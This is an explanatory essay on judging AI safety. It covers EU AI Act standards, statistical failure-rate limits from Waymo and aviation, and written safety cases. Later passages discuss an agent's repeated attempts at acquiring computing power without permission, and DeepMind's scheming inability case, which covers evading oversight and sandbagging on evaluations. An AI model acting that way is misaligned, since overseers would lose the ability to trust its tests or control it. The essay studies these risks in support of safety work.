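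This arrangement lets engineers settle technical questions that few legislators could answer. It also moves decisions with political consequences, such as how to measure bias, into committees that the public rarely hears about. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the European Commission how transparent and inclusive the work on AI standards was. However, ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, had experts involved in the first AI standard from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

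The standards are very late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission revised the request and extended the deadline to August. The standards bodies missed both deadlines.

EN 18286 is the only standard so far with legal force under the AI Act. It covers quality management systems for companies in any sector that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it gained legal force on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. That is why some accounts date its publication to October.

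A company that follows EN 18286 can show that it is well organised, but the standard does not specify how accurate a hiring model should be or how to test it for bias. For now, the company would have to choose and defend its own measures. The delay also affects who assesses a system. A maker of face recognition software may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute "common specifications". If neither exists for the technical requirements when the rules begin to apply, it will have to go to a notified body.

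Legislators responded by postponing the rules for the listed uses by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. In the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council cited late standards and late national authorities as the main reasons. The Commission was also late, publishing its draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline for the final ones. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause.

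The Parliament's timeline dates the adoption of the amendments to 29 May 2026, but according to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved the text on 29 June. Their presidents signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but job applicants have reason to think it demands too little. If a company sells the first copy of its hiring software before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model to private employers without following the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Public authorities and their suppliers have until 2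 August 2030 to comply. Software companies rarely leave a product unchanged for long, so they may soon lose the exemption, but a company could also delay improvements to keep it.

### Voluntary frameworks

Companies can manage AI risk without waiting for the EU. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, groups the work under four headings: govern (assign responsibilities), map (understand the system's setting and possible harms), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide how to respond). Companies choose how much of the framework to use and how much risk to tolerate, and NIST does not certify them.

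ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and a company can pay an outside certifier to check that it meets them. The certificate covers only the management system, so a company could hold one and still sell a poor hiring model. Certification also doesn't provide the presumption of conformity under the AI Act, which only harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal can give.

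Both frameworks are useful to a company that wants to manage risk well. The Act is meant to reach unwilling companies by adding legal duties, fines, and regulators who can demand documents.

### Whether a sound procedure means little harm

The main objection to relying on procedure is that following it does not show that harm is rare. Two companies could complete every step above and document them equally well, even if one sells a model that wrongly puts one good applicant in 50 at the bottom of the list and the other sells a model that does so to one in 5,000. Both would have managed their risks, but the difference matters to applicants.

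Defenders of the Act can reply that the procedure includes measurement. The company has to test against thresholds it fixed in advance and keep collecting data after the sale, so it should know roughly how often its model fails. Defenders can also point out that a failure rate covers only the harms someone thought to count. The company in the example counted shortlisted women because it had first identified discrimination as a risk. Without that step, it might have reported high overall accuracy and never noticed the problem.

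This reply shows that measurement and procedure depend on each other, but it only partly answers the objection. The maker chooses the measure and the threshold, and for most listed uses no outsider checks either before the sale. People who want measured failure rates want someone other than the maker to set the threshold. Currently, a completed procedure is good evidence that a company looked for problems, but much weaker evidence that few remain.

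Nobody can say whether the Act's procedure reduces harm, because its high-risk rules do not yet apply. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Surgeons and nurses use safety checklists to confirm, for example, that they have the right patient and have counted the sponges. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% at eight hospitals around the world that introduced a checklist. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths at 101 hospitals in Ontario, although those hospitals reported using their checklists in nearly every operation. Staff in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks properly, or the first study may have overstated the benefit. Both studies compared hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements could have affected the results. A surgical checklist differs greatly from a risk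 file for hiring software, but a company that assesses itself could also complete the paperwork without doing the checks properly.

EU legislators seem to have anticipated doubts about self-assessment. Under Article 43, the Commission can require notified bodies to assess hiring models and systems for the other listed uses, which makers now assess alone. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents or minimises risks and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. To judge how well self-assessment works, it will need figures on how much harm self-assessed systems cause, but the law will not require any system to go through the procedure for another year.

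## The case for measured failure rates

Some engineers would ask how often a product hurts people before asking how carefully its maker managed the risk. For them, confidence requires a number, such as one serious injury per million hours of use, and a statement of how far off that number could be.

A count of injuries includes those from hazards that nobody thought to list. Anyone can make the count without understanding why a neural network produces a given output. A buyer can use it to compare two products, or a product with the person it replaces, and it can also show that the maker was wrong about the product's safety. But the worst harms are rare, and showing that they are rare enough takes an enormous amount of use.

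### What follows from a clean record

Suppose a hospital tries a dosing program on 300 patients and it makes no dangerous mistakes. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the program fails with probability p for each patient, independently of the others, the chance of n patients without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

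(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With no failures among 300 patients, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were higher, there would be less than a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no failures in 300 patients. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure among the 300 patients would raise the 95% limit to about 1.6%.

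The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant and that the trials resemble real use, with each kind of case coming up as often as it does in practice. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its overall accuracy is 94% if nine-tenths of the test pictures show cats, and 86% if nine-tenths show dogs.

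### Road deaths and flight computers

Road deaths in the United States are rare per mile driven, at 1.09 for every 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to go about 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles.

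Testing also takes the fewest miles when no one dies. To estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would take even longer to measure because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no worse than a human's.

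Aviation engineers commonly set a stricter target, requiring a critical system on an airliner to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at this rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this target would take about 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 34 years with 10,000 machines running constantly.

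Two papers published in 1993 argued that better testing methods would not close this gap. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a limit ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. They calculated that engineers testing 10,000 copies at once should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate. Running tests faster than real time could help with a system that handles one input a day, but a flight computer handles ten or more per second.

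Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Imagine an observer with no prior opinion about a program, who has watched it run for t₀ hours without failing. On their model, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Someone who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about a one in a thousand chance of running another million. She would have to watch it run without a failure for a billion hours before giving it a 50% chance of running a billion more.

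Finding and fixing faults gets slower as the software improves, because testers tend to first find the faults that cause the most failures. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Earlier data on some large systems suggested that about a third of their faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

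Experiments with separately written programs found that using several improved reliability somewhat, but much less than it would have if their failures were independent. If two programs each failed in one hour out of 32,000, and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But independent teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli add that engineers could not establish independence at these failure rates without the testing they were trying to avoid.

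Flight software may still be safe, but nobody can show by testing beforehand that it meets the target. Littlewood and Strigini thought engineers should either deploy such systems while admitting that confidence in them is limited, leave them undeployed, or openly accept a less strict target. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

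### Adding what engineers knew before the test

In practice, most assessors start with some opinion of a system, because they have seen its design, the simulations and the company's earlier products. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability engineers could demonstrate, since that depends on the system and on what else the engineers know about it. Cheap computing had also made it possible to simulate far more testing, although engineers then had to worry about whether the simulator was accurate. Littlewood and Strigini added that careful development is better evidence that a program has no faults at all than that it has any specific small failure rate. They called the chance that a program has no faults its "probability of perfection".

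Littlewood and others at City, University of London, helped develop conservative Bayesian inference, a method for combining such evidence with test results. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts by giving a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could defend so detailed an opinion. In the conservative version, she makes only one or two statements that she can defend and assumes the worst about everything else.

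Let h be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any road driving, that a car's rate is no more than a tenth of h. The least favourable belief consistent with that statement puts the 90% exactly at h/10 and the other 10% just above h, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to catch. After n miles without a death, her confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human is therefore no lower than

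0.9 · e^(−nh/10) / [0.9 · e^(−nh/10) + 0.1 · e^(−nh)]

This reaches 95% after about 76 million miles, compared with 275 million for the basic rule. But if she had been only 50% sure at the start, she would need about 300 million miles, so weak prior evidence would not reduce the driving required. For the aviation target, even an assessor who was 90% sure that the software was perfect would need about 750 million failure-free hours, which would take the 10,000 machines more than eight years.

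Her conclusion then depends on whether she can justify the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a simple formula for judging a development method by its results. If all n previous products met their targets, the next one has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its own. Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, but only if the new product resembles the old ones. Nobody had a convincing way to measure that resemblance for software, and at many AI companies the last product is also barely a year old.

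Engineers can get more from prior evidence by changing the system's design. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby analysed systems in which a complicated component has a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults. Suppose tests show that a neural network misses an obstacle no more than once in 10,000 encounters, and an assessor is 99% sure that a simple radar brake has no design faults. Leaving aside broken hardware, the chance that both miss the obstacle is at most about 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes the calculation as pure arithmetic any engineer can do. The method works for braking because a simple backup exists, but it is hard to think of one for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

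### Waymo's 271 million miles

The fullest test of this approach so far comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares how many crashes they were in, regardless of fault, with how many it would expect human drivers to have over the same distance in the same areas.

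| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent (87 fewer), and those that injured cyclists were 86% less frequent (56 fewer). Among injury crashes, rear-end collisions improved the least. Waymo's cars were in 88 of these, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers.

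The human crash rates depend on several choices. Waymo used police crash reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury crash rate because the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 75%. Waymo's injury crash rates are similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, but human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco, so the reduction is 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco.

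The comparison also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a critic might consider the human benchmark too easy to beat. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for its cars than for vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. A different human benchmark could change the size of Waymo's advantage but is unlikely to eliminate it.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. They found that the robotaxis had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and did not do significantly worse than people in any crash type. The researchers work for Waymo, but the company has to report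 its crashes to NHTSA and publishes the mileage and case numbers, so an outsider can repeat the calculation.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. The figures in the table imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could hardly explain that difference, but three crashes are too few to estimate the death rate with much precision. Even if nobody had died in these crashes, the 3/n upper limit would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A single fatal crash would raise the limit to about 1.7.

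Waymo has tried to fill the gap with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence that the software can avoid crashes caused by human error, but reconstructing those crashes cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

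### What the crash rates left out

Crash rates did not predict the problems Waymo had later in 2026. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that several cars had entered a stretch of road closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that by the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix.

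The published comparison could not have revealed the freeway problem because it covers only surface streets. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare. The comparison also counts crashes, so it would leave out a car that drives into a construction site without hitting anyone, even though that is dangerous. The regulator acted without waiting for an injury, as most of the workers on that road would have wanted.

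Supporters of measurement can reply that companies should also count hazards, which are more common than injuries and so take fewer miles to measure. This is a good idea, but somebody has to choose the categories, such as "entered a closed road", and estimate how often each kind of hazard would lead to a death. The results from city streets are still strong evidence about safety on those streets.

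### Fixing the acceptable rate in advance

Waymo chose its own comparison, and the EU AI Act leaves makers to decide which test thresholds are appropriate. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want a public authority to set the threshold before anyone runs a test. They propose a two-stage certificate.

In the first stage, the authority publishes the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of conditions under which the system must meet it, ε. For a camera that detects pedestrians, ε might specify how much glare or blur to allow. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which implies that society tolerates the crashes that still happen when drivers obey it. Engineers cannot derive δ, because it depends on a judgement about how much harm to accept.

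The second stage is a statistical test. The tester takes a picture the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies within ε. For each copy, she records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, she can use the curve to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. She repeats this with many randomly chosen pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ. She doesn't need to see inside the network, so an outside body could run the test.

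The certificate covers ordinary variation within ε, but not deliberate attacks, unfair treatment of some groups, or conditions the authority failed to include. If the scores do not fit a bell curve, the tester generally has to narrow ε or give up on a certificate. This often happens with language models when the alterations are random typing errors.

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an emergency braking system and borrow aviation's target of one failure per billion hours. They divide this allowance among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. They present the example as a proof of concept and did not certify a real car, which would probably be impossible with this target. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a tester with 1,000 copies of a picture will rarely see anything beyond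 three or four. The result would therefore depend on an assumption about the shape of the curve beyond the observed data. The method's errors were below 1% on networks small enough for an exact count, but that is little evidence that it can accurately estimate a probability of one in a billion.

The margin for sampling error is also a problem. Levy and Perl use a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, which lets a developer work out in advance how many pictures to test. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, it gives

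n = ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a million pictures a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. For a margin of one in 1,000, the same formula gives about 2.3 million pictures, which a laboratory could easily test. The proposal looks practical for modest targets, where it would give the public much firmer information than a maker's statement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

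Aviation is also a less helpful precedent than Levy and Perl suggest. They write that investigators have never attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under DO-178, the industry's standard, but this depends on what counts as a failure. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor as its designers had specified. Aviation authorities also did not verify the billion-hour target by measurement. Littlewood and Strigini, with some irony, summarised an earlier version of the standard as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody could prove that software met the requirement.

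### Agents that can try again

Unlike a camera that fails to detect a pedestrian in time, an AI agent that fails at a task can learn from the attempt and try again. This matters when the task is something its developers don't want it to do, such as acquiring computing power without permission.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out how much a developer can conclude when an agent fails every test of such a task. They reanalysed results from 2024, when researchers divided a task into four stages and gave Google's Gemini 1.0 models ten attempts each at every stage, with each attempt starting from a prepared position. Each model failed all 40 attempts. If a developer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has no more than a 1% chance of completing the whole task, how many attempts at individual stages can the developer allow in real use?

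The answer is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The clean record is compatible with a success rate of almost 9% at each stage. At that rate, an agent that has to start again after each failure will get the four successes in a row it needs about once in 16,600 tries, while an agent that saves its work needs only four successes in total. Real agents can often save files and return to them later, so the lower figure will sometimes apply, and an agent that runs all day could make ten attempts in a morning.

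Even these figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a stage in real use than it was in the tests, whatever has happened before. The tests cannot confirm this. The assumption fails if the agent improves with practice, and the calculation is also wrong if the agent finds a way around a stage. The outcomes of different attempts may also share a cause. For example, if an agent succeeds whenever a certain password is weak, its attempts will tend to succeed or fail together, and multiplying the stage probabilities will badly understate the risk.

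### After a software update

A measured failure rate applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could be worse than the old one by any amount. Strictly speaking, earlier test results no longer count after an update, and engineers have to run the new version for a long time to regain their confidence.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. It argues that splitting them up would leave too few crashes per version for firm conclusions, and that researchers who study other safety technology routinely combine data from several manufacturers. Combining the miles makes sense for judging whether Waymo's cars have prevented injuries so far, but a passenger today has more reason to care about the current version.

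How much an update matters depends on how rare the harm is. If a company's cars drive 5 million miles a week and get new software every six weeks, each version covers 30 million miles. Human drivers would have about 113 injury crashes over that distance, at the rate in Waymo's comparison, and the company would notice within weeks if a new version were that bad. But 30 million miles without a death give an upper limit of 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. The company would replace each version long before it could learn whether that version's death rate was as low as that of human drivers.

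Discarding all the earlier evidence would be too strict, since most updates change only a little, but it is hard to know which ones. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after any material update, and a tester could at least rerun an automated test quickly. Waymo decides whether to release each version by testing it against preset criteria and reviewing the argument that it is safe enough. It then uses the crash data to check whether that process works.

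Records of a system's past behavior may not show how it would behave after a change. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had logs of 7,200 runs of an agent in an isolated test environment and wanted to decide whether to adopt either of two new safety rules, both of which would refuse risky actions and let the agent try something else. The logs alone were not enough for either decision because the old system had never refused an action, so there was no record of what the agent would do after a refusal. The researchers had to return to saved points in the runs that the new rules would have interrupted and let the agent continue from there. They reached the same two decisions as a live trial, with about half as many calls to the agent.

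## The case for a written safety argument open to challenge

A test result is evidence of safety only if someone can explain why it applies to the system people will use. Waymo's crash rate on city streets, for example, was a poor guide to how its cars would behave on freeways. A safety case sets out that explanation in writing, from the broadest claim down to each piece of evidence, so that critics can challenge it.

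Advocates of a written safety argument think it is necessary because no single test or certificate covers a whole system in the setting where it is used. A hospital could have excellent test results for a program that reads scans, a quality management certificate for the program's maker, and training records for all hospital staff. Patients could still be hurt because nobody had asked what happens when the network goes down.

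### Windscale and Piper Alpha

Safety cases come from British heavy industry. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces them to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the country's worst nuclear accident. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date their formal introduction in the nuclear industry to 1965. Railways and the armed forces adopted them later.

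On 6 July 1988, explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Until then, offshore companies had followed detailed government rules. According to Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, these rules encouraged companies to comply with them instead of assessing the risks of their own platforms. A public inquiry into the disaster, led by the judge Lord Cullen, recommended requiring each operator to submit a written safety case to the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The safety case would have to show that the operator had reduced the risk from major accidents to the lowest level that was reasonably practicable. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), it would be unlawful after 30 November 1995 to run an installation without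 an accepted safety case.

This put the burden of proof on the operator. An inspector who doubted a fire wall no longer had to find a rule it broke, because the operator had to show that the people behind it would be safe. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the maker of a hiring model has to document its reasoning but can sell the model without persuading anyone outside the company.

HSE accepted all 225 safety cases for existing installations, but Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that HSE accepted many of them only after operators committed to major improvements. By March 1995 its assessors had sent operators 588 notes about problems that would or might prevent acceptance. Operators responded with changes such as new equipment and better fire protection for escape routes.

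### A safety case for sorting X-rays

Suppose a hospital's emergency department X-rays the chests of 20,000 adults a year, and 200 of them have a collapsed lung. A program sorts the images into an urgent list, which radiologists read within an hour, and a routine list, which can wait until the next day. The hospital might set out its safety case like this:

| Part | What the hospital writes | Evidence |
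|---|---|---|
| Top claim | On average, the program's sorting will make no more than four patients a year with a collapsed lung wait over an hour | The rest of the argument |
| Operating conditions | The current version of the program, used on adults in this department | Purchase records and a written policy |
| Sub-claim | The program puts at least 98% of collapsed lungs on the urgent list | It did so for 990 of 1,000 collapsed lungs from the past five years |
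| Sub-claim | Radiologists read every urgent image within an hour | Reading times from a three-month trial |
| Side condition | The program cannot delay these patients in any other way | Engineers' review of possible failures |

If the program misses 2% of 200 collapsed lungs a year, four patients will wait too long, so the top claim follows from the sub-claims and the side condition. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want every step to work like this where possible, so that the claims below guarantee the conclusion rather than just make it seem likely. Then "doubts have nowhere to hide", because anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a particular claim below it.

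A defeater is a stated reason that the argument could fail. Suppose a radiographer reads the draft and points out that the sickest patients cannot stand, so staff X-ray them in bed with a portable machine. All 1,000 test images came from the fixed machine. When a patient is lying down, the escaped air collects in a different place and is harder to see. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of objection an undercutting defeater, because it challenges whether the evidence supports the claim but does not show that the claim is false.

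They suggest weighing evidence by asking how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. One common measure, for evidence e and claim c, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Here c is the claim that the program catches 98% of collapsed lungs on portable images. The program would probably do equally well on the fixed machine's images whether or not c was true. If both probabilities are 0.9, the measure is 0/1.8, or zero, so the test of 1,000 images is no evidence about portable ones. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to numbers.

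The hospital then tests the program on 200 portable images of collapsed lungs, and the program misses 30. This result is a rebutting defeater, meaning evidence that a claim is false. If 50 of the year's 200 collapsed lungs appear on portable images, the program will miss about 7.5 of those and 1.5 of the other 150. The total is about nine missed patients a year, more than twice what the top claim allows.

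To repair the argument, the hospital changes the system so that every portable image skips the program and goes straight to the urgent list. Even if the program misses 2% of the remaining 150 collapsed lungs, only three patients a year will wait too long. But the urgent list is now longer, and in a new trial the one radiologist on duty at night cannot keep up. The sub-claim about reading times no longer holds, so the hospital adds a second radiologist at night and measures again.

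Some doubts will remain. Perhaps only eight of the test images came from patients who had already had lung surgery, and the hospital cannot get more soon. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), someone has to refute each defeater (a reason to doubt the argument), reduce its effect, or knowingly accept it. If a doubt is significant and nobody can remove or reduce it, the safety case has failed. The medical director might accept this doubt in writing because the hospital sees only two or three such patients a year.

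The finished argument covers only delay. The hospital would need another claim, with its own evidence, to show that radiologists still read the routine list carefully.

### Arguing that a model lacks an ability

The hospital knew what its program was supposed to do, but developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, often find out what a model can do only after training it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes other difficulties. There is often no agreed right answer to test against, so developers argue that a system is no worse than what people used before. A company may also build its product on another company's model, which can change without notice.

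Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and compiled a catalogue of claims, arguments and evidence, with templates for combining them. One template is for updating a safety case after a model changes, and another for comparing a system with the process it replaces. As with surgical checklists, people could fill in the templates without thinking about the particular system.

Many safety cases for frontier models use an inability argument, which holds that a model is not capable enough to cause a given harm. The developer works out what the model would have to do to cause the harm, designs safer "proxy" tasks that require the same skills, and shows that the model fails them. This is attractive because a developer who can show that a model is unable to plan a serious cyberattack, for example, doesn't have to prove that it would never try.

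In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. To cause such harm, the model would need to be as good as the best humans at evading oversight and have a basic awareness of its own situation. It did poorly on proxy tests of both.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tested this argument from outside the company. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these skills on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that mattered, that the model lacked them in real use.

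The reviewers thought the tests were too narrow. DeepMind had mostly run them on the model alone, without the tools and stored information it might have in use. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability. A model that could do the tasks but was sandbagging would fail the tests, so failing them does not show that a model lacks the ability. Similarly, images from the fixed machine could not show how the program would do on images from portable ones.

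Barrett and colleagues also looked for ways an AI system could cause severe harm without any skill at evading oversight. In one scenario, an engineer gives a coding agent access to important systems, the agent changes some settings, and a colleague approves the change without seeing the danger. When customer demand rises, the new settings cause a huge outage. Something similar happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers' other example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is less convincing because the loss falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

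These accidents count against DeepMind's top claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if its aims were wrong. A reader who looked only at that claim would think it covered ordinary mistakes as well. The accidents don't refute the argument DeepMind made in most of its text, which was about a model secretly pursuing its own aims.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument and for listing many of the defeaters itself. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the argument to decide on a release or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release.

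Even a sound inability argument holds only for a limited time. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors within four months. Companies are trying to make their models better at planning and at understanding their own situation, and both skills weaken the argument.

Feakins and colleagues object that developers usually write these safety cases after they have built the model. Engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the decisions made throughout its design as well as by test results. Developers of a frontier model could likewise leave information about weapons out of the training data and explain that choice in the safety case. They could then argue from more than test results, though they would still have to show that leaving the information out had worked.

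### The Nimrod and the chosen conclusion

People who write a safety case usually want to show that the system is safe, so they may look for support and stop when they have enough. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has made this criticism for years. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) summarises her view that developers should instead try to show how a system could become unsafe.

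The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. BAE Systems, the aerospace company, drew it up with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no automatic fire suppression.

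Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his explanation that people assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the work as a "tick-box" exercise. They did not properly deal with 40% of the risks, including the one that killed the crew. Few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew the safety case existed.

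Haddon-Cave (2017) wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that military safety cases in general tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies". Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railways during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. Operators left the writing to consultants, and auditors checked the paperwork without asking whether the argument was any good.

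Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases "invaluable", and thought that a careful one would have saved the Nimrod. He wanted them to be short, to give a major role to the people who fly and repair the aircraft, and to be renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. But according to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence and other authorities have considered risk cases and rejected them.

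To counter this bias, Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to write a countercase, a full argument that the system is *not* safe. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument wrote three, one of which challenged its reliance on proxy tests. But independence alone is not enough, because the Nimrod had an independent adviser and its safety case was still flawed. An adviser also needs time, information and a reason to object, which are matters for independent audit.

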